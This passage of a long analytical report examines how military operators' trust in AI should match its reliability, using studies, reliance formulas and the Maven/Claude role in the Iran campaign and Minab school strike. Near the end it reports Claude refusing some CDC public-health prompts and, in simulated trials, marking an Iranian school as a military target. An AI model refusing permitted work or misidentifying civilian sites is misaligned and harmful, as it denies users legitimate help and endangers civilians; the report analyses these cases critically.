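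Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service about how their opinions had developed, what they understood about it and which stories they had heard. Pilots generally trusted the system. They trusted it more when they heard about pilots it had saved, and less when it intervened unnecessarily or they feared it would interfere with their flying. A widely shared cockpit recording from 2016 shows a student blacking out in a hard turn before the system pulls his aircraft out of a dive. The recording is probably more persuasive than most briefings, but it doesn't show how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

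Another survey compared experienced pilots with novices. Both groups trusted Auto GCAS about equally, but novices showed more potential for complacency, a difference that a questionnaire measuring only trust would have missed.

Auto GCAS has several advantages over Patriot. It does one narrow job and needs no supervision. A pilot can usually tell immediately when it intervenes wrongly, and an unconscious pilot has no alternative to it. The number of aircraft saved is strong evidence of its value, but calibrated trust also requires figures for unnecessary interventions and for crashes it failed to prevent. Designers of a targeting aid can copy the demonstrations and the restraint, but they can't assume that users will notice the aid's mistakes as easily.

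### Does knowing about AI help?

Armed forces could also teach operators about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined how such knowledge relates to reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and several American allies.

Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI offered an identification, and participants could change theirs. Some participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, while others read that testing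 was still under way. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The measure of background combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could leave operators more inclined to accept its advice than if they had received no training.

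The experiment can't establish that, because nobody received a course and people with more background may have differed in other ways. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily automation bias, since the advice may be right. During practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser.

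Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

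Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, while the choice of description made little difference to the public. This result is the most useful for instructors because it suggests that operators can act on test evidence if they receive it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. But cadets also did better during practice (77 per cent correct against 52), and the public took the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely used. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but cadets may differ from the public in ways nobody measured.

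The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce aversion to algorithms. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because the researchers describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there would be about 1,560 such rounds, and the analysis contains 1,592 trials. If so, many people counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

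### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a much closer relationship between operators and AI, like that between a handler and a military working dog. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but learns through long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks operators of opaque systems likewise need familiarity more than a full technical explanation.

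Under his proposal, future handlers would join while developers are still training the AI. They would learn what data it uses, watch its mistakes and try to trick or "break" it. In the field, they would judge whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and they would be responsible for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help technicians investigate failures and have a say in any retraining.

Wood discusses several weaknesses in the comparison between dogs and AI. Unlike a dog, networked software can repeat an error across many weapons at once. Handlers would also need to watch for different signs, because a dog may fail out of fear, whereas an AI may fail because of bad data or enemy interference. Soldiers may become too attached to machines, and Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. It is also unclear how an AI could show what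 people take to be sincere loyalty, as a dog can.

A dog handler may work with the same dog for years, but an AI model can change in a month, and an AI handler's instincts about the old version may mislead her about the new one. Handlers also need feedback to develop good intuition, and they may not get it in combat. Wood argues for the approach but reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether handlers would judge a system better than well-briefed operators.

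Still, trying to break a system is a good way to find the tough cases that Hawley wants in training. Thousands of operators can't all join a developer's project, but a few experienced ones could. They could turn the failures they find into exercises for their units, and repeat the work for each major update. A programme office would need to write their access into the contract.

### Weapons that leave only seconds

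Much of the current discussion still treats trust as something to increase. Barrett (2026) reported on a counter-drone panel at the September 2026 Air and Space Cyber Conference in *‘It’s not science fiction’*. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that operators facing a mass of drones have only seconds to act, so they need to trust that a directed-energy weapon will work and spare their scarce interceptors. He expects people to start "in the loop" and eventually move outside it. Panellists also warned about fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight.

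The speed of these attacks is a real argument for automation, as it was for Patriot in 1991. But Hiatt's company benefits if crews trust its weapons. A crew outside the loop can't check each shot, so it has to learn beforehand which drones the weapon can't stop, which friendly aircraft it might misidentify, and when to switch it off. Training with AI agents is harder because an agent may take different steps each time, so a crew can't simply memorise its faults.

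Simulators can provide some of this practice. Defense News reported in July 2026 that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Whether that trust is justified will depend partly on how often the simulated aircraft fail and whether pilots notice the failures.

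## Measuring whether reliance matches reliability

An instructor who builds failures into an exercise still has to check whether the operators' trust matches the system's reliability. She can ask them how much they trust the system, record what they do with its advice, or score how well they and the system perform together. These measures can give different results. In an early experiment on calibration by Bauhs and Cooke (1994), information about an expert system gave users a better idea of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice (described in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*).

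| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What operators say about their trust | Whether they act on it, and whether the system deserves it |
| Accepting and overriding | What operators did with each piece of advice | Why they did it, and what they would have done without the advice |
| Checking | Whether operators looked at other evidence first | Whether they understood what they saw |
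| Team performance | How often operator and system reach the right result together | Whether the operator or the system was responsible for it |

### Questionnaires

A trust questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000 is still among the most widely used. The Jian scale has twelve statements, which users rate from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements mostly express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and add all twelve ratings for a total between 12 and 84.

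Adding the ratings together assumes that distrust is a lack of trust. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in simulations. They used factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found one group for trust and another for distrust.

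The single total can therefore hide an important difference between operators. Suppose one operator gives every statement a 4. Another thinks the system works well but might hurt somebody, so her ratings add up to 42 on the trust statements and 34 on the distrust statements. Both operators score 48, even though the first has no strong view and the second has a worry that someone should look into.

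People also fill in questionnaires carelessly. Wright and colleagues discarded 101 of their 604 questionnaires. Some were incomplete or came from stand-ins for missing participants. Others had the same answer to all twelve statements, had contradictory answers, or were completed in less than six seconds.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine statements. Four concern how well the user understands the system, including its limitations, and five concern how well it performs. Separate scores help an instructor spot operators who may be at risk of overtrust because they rate the performance highly but report little understanding. But operators may think they understand limits they have never encountered, so a short quiz on the system's known failures would test their understanding better.

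Neither questionnaire has a correct score. An average rating of 6 out of 7 could be about right for the surveillance console in clear air and far too high for the same console in dust.

### Accepting, checking and overriding

Trust scores may not predict what operators do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated cockpit tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could hand any task to automation, which was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in two. They filled in the Jian trust scale after each trial, and their scores didn't predict how much they used the automation. The type of task made more difference. The aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, but system monitoring in only 24.

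The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90 per cent. This may have been sensible rather than poor calibration. Their scores rose with their use of the automation, so even the weaker version may have done better than a busy pilot working by hand. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference within five minutes, and the study is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use.

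Ranes and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which a pilot starts the automation unprompted, from compliance, in which the pilot starts it after a prompt. Pilots were more likely to comply when their workload was high. If a log records both as "use", an analyst could therefore mistake an overloaded pilot for a trusting one. Ranes and colleagues left heart rate and eye movements out of the analysis, reasoning that physiological measures reflect stress more than trust.

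Records of how often operators check a system's labels can reveal a problem before anyone accepts a wrong one. Suppose an operator checks nine in ten labels against the second sensor in the morning but only one in ten by evening, even though the light has got worse. She may be growing complacent, even if every label so far has been right. But the records can't show whether she understood the sensor's output.

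### Two operators using the same AI

A record of which advice operators accepted is much more useful if someone later establishes which advice was right. Suppose an AI judges whether each of 100 vehicles is a launcher and gets 80 right. Two operators see the same answers, and rejecting an answer means choosing the opposite.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
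| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All answers accepted | 90 of 100 (90%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |
| Correct final decisions | 72 + 2 = 74 | 72 + 16 = 88 |

A's team does worse than the AI would have done alone, and B's does better. The two operators accept right answers equally often, so the whole difference comes from how often they accept wrong ones. A accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so there is no sign that she can tell them apart. A manager who saw only the overall acceptance rates might miss this and conclude that B was slightly too sceptical of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time.

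Operators with the same overall acceptance rate can also get very different results. A third operator who accepted 61 right answers and 15 wrong ones would match B's 76 per cent, but would make only 66 correct decisions (61 right answers accepted and 5 wrong ones rejected). Accepting 80 per cent of the answers because the AI is right 80 per cent of the time is also a poor policy. Someone who accepted 80 answers at random would, on average, accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones and make 68 correct decisions, whereas accepting every answer would give 80.

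In general, let r be the AI's reliability, a the share of its right answers that the operator accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Then

overall acceptance = ra + (1 − r)w

team accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − w).

The team does better than the AI alone if the operator corrects more errors than she introduces, which means

(1 − r)(1 − w) > r(1 − a).

Both operators introduce 8 errors by rejecting right answers, but B corrects 16 and A corrects only 2. As the AI improves, it becomes harder for an operator to correct more errors than she introduces. If the AI were 95 per cent reliable and B still rejected a tenth of its right answers, she would introduce 9.5 errors in every 100 answers. The AI would make only 5 errors for her to correct, so she would do better to accept every answer.

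Testers will find w harder to measure than a, because a good system gives few wrong answers. With only 20 wrong answers to go on, B's 4 out of 20 is consistent with a long-run rate of about 6 to 44 per cent. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time would have to give nearly 670 answers to produce that many wrong ones. Testers can plant errors instead, but the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because every operator would catch obvious errors and so look like B.

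### Asking for the operator's own answer first

Accepting advice isn't evidence of reliance if the operator would have given the same answer anyway. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer both before and after the advice, as Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task did. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) use measures that focus on what people do when they disagree with the advice. For yes-or-no answers, the two main ones are:

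- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Suppose operator B had first answered alone and got 77 right. The AI was right about 20 of the 23 vehicles she got wrong, and she switched to its answer for 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. The AI was wrong about 17 vehicles she had got right, and she kept her answer for 16, so her relative self-reliance is 94 per cent. She still ends with 72 right answers accepted, 4 wrong ones accepted and 88 correct decisions, but she had already agreed with the AI in 60 of those 72 cases. She rejected 8 of the 20 AI answers that would have corrected her, so even the better operator shows some undertrust.

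Numerical estimates, such as distances, need a different rule. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts switching to a more accurate estimate as good reliance, even if the advice was itself inaccurate.

An operator with ten seconds to decide has no time to answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice, and committing to a first answer may make her reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also uses a method that needs no first answer, comparing people who received advice with a control group who didn't. If 40 per cent of the control group call a launcher a lorry, but 10 per cent do so after correct advice from the AI, the advice has reduced errors by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75 per cent. This rate describes a group, so it can't identify which operators need more training.

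Most of the evidence on these measures comes from people unlike military operators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The review also found little research on how reliance develops over time, which matters for crews who use the same system for months. The formulas apply equally well to trained crews, but those crews' scores may differ from the typical scores in these experiments.

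### Team performance

A commander cares most about the team's results, but those results alone don't show whether an operator trusts the AI too much or too little. An operator who rejected all 20 of the AI's wrong answers but accepted only 54 of its right ones would make 74 correct decisions, the same number as operator A, who trusts the AI too much. This operator trusts it too little, so training that helped one could make the other worse. Counting correct decisions also gives the same weight to missing a launcher as to mistaking a lorry for one.

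Crews can also perform well by avoiding the automation. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes live-fire gunnery by crews who operated crewed and uncrewed vehicles together. The crews often achieved qualifying scores but reported low to moderate trust in the team. Even after substantial training, they chose to do many tasks manually. Their scores therefore reflect the soldiers' skill as much as the performance of the autonomy.

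*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers compare the results of people working with AI to those of people working alone, instead of measuring overreliance or underreliance. This is a sensible minimum test of whether the AI is useful, but testers should also compare the team with the AI working alone. For example, an operator who makes 65 correct decisions alone and 74 with the AI has improved, but the team still does worse than the AI if it makes 80 alone.

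### The Pentagon's centre for calibrated trust

In 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explains that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust. The centre was to develop ways to produce assurance evidence and to measure whether people's trust was calibrated. The Department of Defense's slide deck *Cognitive Autonomy* also lists workforce education and experiments with service members among the centre's tasks.

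The centre published a guidebook on 11 April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues wrote it to advise on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the system's trustworthiness and its operators' trust. *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026) quotes its definition of calibrated trust as a process in which people try to place an appropriate amount of trust in a machine, given its strengths and weaknesses. This definition is close to Lee and See's idea of calibration, but a tester still has to decide how much trust is appropriate and how to measure it.

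An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey set out to measure soldiers' trust in armed AI systems. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its work with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six kinds of event. The main systems were armed drones and four-legged robots.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
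| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four kinds of drone, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and a four-legged robot in simulation |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them with simulated munitions, by day and night |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
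| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 used drones to drop training rounds, and 6 others practised with an armed four-legged robot |

One strength of the design is that soldiers at several events filled in questionnaires before training, after training and after using the equipment, so researchers can study how their trust changed. The researchers also spent a month with units before, during and after the force-on-force exercises, and recorded commanders and operators with microphones and body cameras. These recordings could show whether soldiers who said they trusted a drone still kept checking on it.

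At the live-fire event, the researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups, each of which was to use a drone with a different level of success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to align the weapon's sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the drone failures an important data point on trust. The failures could be informative, because soldiers' trust should fall after they watch every drone break, but the paper gives no trust scores, so readers can't tell whether it did.

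### A questionnaire that may not measure trust

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire, with help from West Point experts, because existing ones had been developed mainly with civilians and young service members who had little operational experience. Soldiers answering it compared an AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier who looks out for them, on tasks such as covering a flank, staying concealed and avoiding friendly fire.

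A factor analysis of answers from the force-on-force, integration and virtual events produced four groups of questions. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth, oddly, consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They suggested that confusing questions, including some that combined two questions in one, might be part of the reason.

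Soldiers' trust may still be measurable. Only 67 soldiers took part in those three events, a small number for factor analysis, and they used different equipment. The first two groups of questions also resemble the separate trust and distrust scores that Wright and colleagues found in the Jian scale. A revised questionnaire could start with those two groups.

In a companion paper, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 130 soldiers and found that they judged the whole weapon, including its weight, mobility and power supply. This may also make trust scores hard to interpret, because a low score may reflect a problem with the battery rather than the AI.

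The wording of the question also seems to matter. When 22 soldiers stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted, the average was between 70 and 80 per cent. In written answers to another questionnaire, soldiers wanted an AI to be at least 90 per cent accurate at telling friend from foe, and some would accept no risk of friendly fire. The groups were small, and the researchers advise caution about the thresholds. Soldiers also wanted to know how often a system had succeeded and failed on similar missions. That information would help calibrate their trust more than a further questionnaire would.

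*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a March 2025 briefing, presented only the first two groups of questions and listed plans for more sessions with soldiers and work on override controls. The paper on the 114 soldiers said future funding would support a full analysis of the data. As of December 2026, no revised trust scale appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the centre is still active. The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 said the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems were not yet comprehensive or mature.

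### Should a trust score decide a purchase?

Plummer's proposed operator trust assessment would need a way to measure trust, and there is a good case for including trust in a system's requirements early. SERC's *Trusted AI Systems Engineering Challenge* describes a competition in which teams designed AI-enabled systems and tried them in simulation, and reports that explicit trust requirements proved essential for every team. These requirements also give a programme office a reason to find typical users and pay for trials before the design is settled.

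A minimum questionnaire score would be a poor way to write that requirement, because a system could meet it by being highly trusted, whether or not it deserved that trust. Operator A disputes fewer of the AI's answers than Operator B does, so she might well rate the AI higher, even though she makes worse decisions with it.

People also tend to game a measure once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a contract requires an average trust rating of 5 out of 7, and 30 operators try the system. Twenty of them give it an average of 5.5 and the other ten an average of 3, so the overall average is 4.7. The vendor then persuades the programme office to exclude five of the unhappy operators by arguing that they had too little training. The average rises to 5.0 and the system passes unchanged. The vendor could also hand out the questionnaire right after a successful demonstration,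 and operators may feel pressure to give high ratings if their commander wants the equipment.

Acceptance rates are harder to game if the contract sets separate limits for right and wrong advice. It might require crews to accept at least 90 per cent of right advice and at most 20 per cent of wrong advice, under each set of conditions. A vendor that only makes operators more enthusiastic will probably raise both rates and exceed the limit for wrong advice. The vendor could still pass by including only obvious errors in the test, so independent testers should choose the cases and keep them secret until the trial.

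A limit on how often operators accept wrong advice makes sense only if they have some way to recognise it. If a crew performs best by accepting all of the system's advice, the buyer should instead set a requirement for the system's reliability.

Repeated measurement would also help, because a vendor can prepare for one survey before a purchasing decision much more easily than for a series of trials with different crews. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, argue that the DoD should treat testing as a process that starts early in a system's life rather than as a single event.

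Questionnaires are still worth using in those trials, preferably anonymously and without a pass mark. If scores are low, testers should find out whether the problem is the model, the screen or the battery. They can also check the questionnaire by giving operators a deliberately weakened version of the system in a simulator, without saying which version they have. If the operators have seen enough errors to notice the difference but rate both versions equally highly, their scores are a poor guide to whether they should rely on either.

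## Keeping confidence current after fielding

The card for the drone's vehicle detector may be accurate when the operator receives it and wrong a few months later. A software update can change which vehicles the detector misses. The unit may move from summer farmland to a snowy valley, or start treating an absence of boxes as proof that an area is clear. An enemy who discovers that netting hides vehicles from the detector will use more of it. An operator who has found a vehicle in nearly every box may stop checking the boxes. Even without these changes, any database the system uses will go out of date as the places it describes change.

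Updates are a bigger problem with generative models, such as the language models that draft plans and summaries. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts them with the Pentagon's older AI systems, which do one task and stay fixed. Officials could test an older system once and field it for years. A generative model does many tasks and changes often, so its test results may soon describe a version no longer in use.

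### A maintenance loop and its weak points

Officials approving an autonomous weapon must verify that someone is monitoring for changes like these. Monitoring helps only if it leads to action, which takes about six steps.

| Step | For the drone's vehicle detector | Where it often breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Log outcomes | Record what the operator found in each box | Nobody learns the truth about many outputs |
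| Detect a change | Compare recent boxes with the test results | Known outcomes arrive too slowly |
| Retest affected tasks | Repeat the trials that the change may have made obsolete | Nobody can tell which tasks an update affects |
| Revise limits | Remove a use or a condition from the approval | The unit has come to depend on that use |
| Tell operators | Issue a new card and withdraw the old one | The warning is late or too vague to follow |
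| Retrain | Practise with examples of the new failure | The crews are already deployed |

Logging is easy for this detector because the operator sees straight away whether a box contains a vehicle. The earlier safeguard withdrew the claim of reliability if fewer than 75 of the first 100 boxes were correct, and the unit could apply the same rule to every later batch of 100. If the detector still gets 85 per cent of boxes right, only about three batches in 1,000 will trigger a false alarm. If its accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent, each batch has about an 84 per cent chance of revealing the problem. A crew that sees 50 boxes a day would complete a batch every two days.

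The surveillance console is much harder to monitor. Suppose it produces ten "launcher" labels a day, and the unit eventually learns whether one of those ten was correct. Collecting 100 known outcomes then takes 100 days. If the unit gets a new model every month, those outcomes will come from a mix of four versions.

Those outcomes are also a biased sample. Units tend to investigate what they attacked, so they learn little about labels the operator rejected and almost nothing about launchers the console missed. A successful strike can be misleading, because an image of the damage may show that a missile hit the intended building but not that the building was a military target. An independent team can partly correct these problems by investigating a random sample that includes rejected labels and unlabeled stretches of video.

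Retesting updated models can require a large number of trials. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. If each vendor released a new model every three months, and testers ran the 299 trials described earlier on each of ten tasks for each release, they would need about 96,000 trials a year. Repeating only the tasks affected by an update would reduce that number, but an update to a language model may affect any of them.

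The later steps depend on people with other priorities. A commander who relies on a system may not want to narrow its approved uses during a campaign. Operators also need a warning they can act on, unlike the Army's message about Patriot's "very long run times". Ten minutes with pictures of the new failure would probably help a deployed crew more than a revised manual.

Vendors need to hear about failures too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Anthropic's language model Claude refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic knew, it worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A refusal is easy to notice and report. On Claude Gov, the version for national security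 users, a monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or directly observe how the military uses the model. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but because of it Anthropic learns about a wrong answer on a mission only if someone in government reports it.

### Maven and Claude in Operation Epic Fury

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, cutting hours or days of work to minutes. Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the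 weapons.

Accounts of Claude's part differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be true if the software proposed sites and officers turned them into targets. The difference matters because a person who receives a ranked target may think someone has already found out what is there, whereas she would know that a "point of interest" still has to be investigated.

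*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Senate testimony in which Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, praised an AI tool used in the campaign. He did not identify the tool as Maven. He said it converts Top Secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and delivers it to cockpits and drone control stations in two or three seconds, which would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days.

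The claim is plausible because a warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless to a pilot. But Conley gave no figures, and nobody can directly observe how many aircraft Iran would have shot down without the tool. His command could compare similar flights with and without the warnings. It should also count false alarms and any secrets the software released by mistake, since people supervise the process rather than carrying out each step.

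Public evidence about civilian harm is less favourable. In *Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) analysed the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the campaign itself may have changed, but it does count against assuming that faster analysis protects civilians.

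The main criticism of Maven's use in Iran concerns the time available to check targets. Witnesses at the September hearing that Oliverio covered said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. If checking one target against recent imagery and public records takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 takes 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 people. Software that produces the list in minutes doesn't shorten these checks, so a commander who wants both speed and checking has to add reviewers or start the checks before the war.

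### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults.

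The outdated record behind the strike, held in US databases, listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. Military Times reported that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them, but the system they used was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

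The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, but an official told KEYT that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years.

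AI's role is much less certain. Most of what the public knows comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Torpey summarises. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the unpublished review. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) covers whether Claude was involved.

| Claim about AI's role | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maven recommended the site as a first-day target | Alleged | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
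| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions | Alleged | The same officials, who could not explain why staff expected this |
| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence | Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Claude helped to select the school | Unknown | Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role it played |

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake in wartime. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures, the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed three failures, which were overreliance on Maven, bad intelligence and old satellite imagery.

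These accounts are compatible. A human error had been in the database for years before the campaign. If the officials are right about overreliance, Maven passed the error on to people who thought the software would have caught it. A line on an operator's card such as "Does not check whether a record is out of date" would have corrected that belief. But someone would probably have written that line only after asking users what they thought Maven did and comparing their answers with its actual functions.

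Speed probably removed the last chance to catch the error. According to Bloomberg's sources, the pace of more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the department's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the launch. But the US had years to find the mistake before the war. If ten of 1,000 target records are stale, a random check of 50 has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a check of 260 has a 95 per cent chance. Finding one would have shown commanders that the database needed a full review.

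The case also shows why "target hit" is a poor measure of success. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so Minab would count in the system's favour if the log recorded only accuracy.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that when nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it. That can happen, but in the Bloomberg account, some of Maven's users apparently made optimistic guesses about what they didn't know instead.

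### The checks added after Minab

Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is a sensible use of software, which is well suited to comparing thousands of records with recent images.

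The new checks could still let more stale records through than before if people rely on them too much. Suppose ten records in 1,000 are stale and human reviewers catch half, so five get through. Software that independently catches 40 per cent of stale records would reduce this to three if the reviewers kept working as before. If they left the checking to the software, six would get through. Central Command therefore needs to know how many stale records the software misses as well as how many it catches. Testers could find out by planting outdated records in an exercise.

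They should also turn each known failure into a test for every later model. In a similar effort, Vals AI, an outside evaluator, ran simulated trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This doesn't show what Claude did in February, because Opus 5.5 is a newer, commercial model and no targeting staff reviewed its answers. The result is worrying if the model had evidence that the building was a school, but if it had only an outdated record, the result reflects the record more than the model.

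### Who may limit a fielded model

Anthropic's contracts for military use of Claude prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the DoD asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

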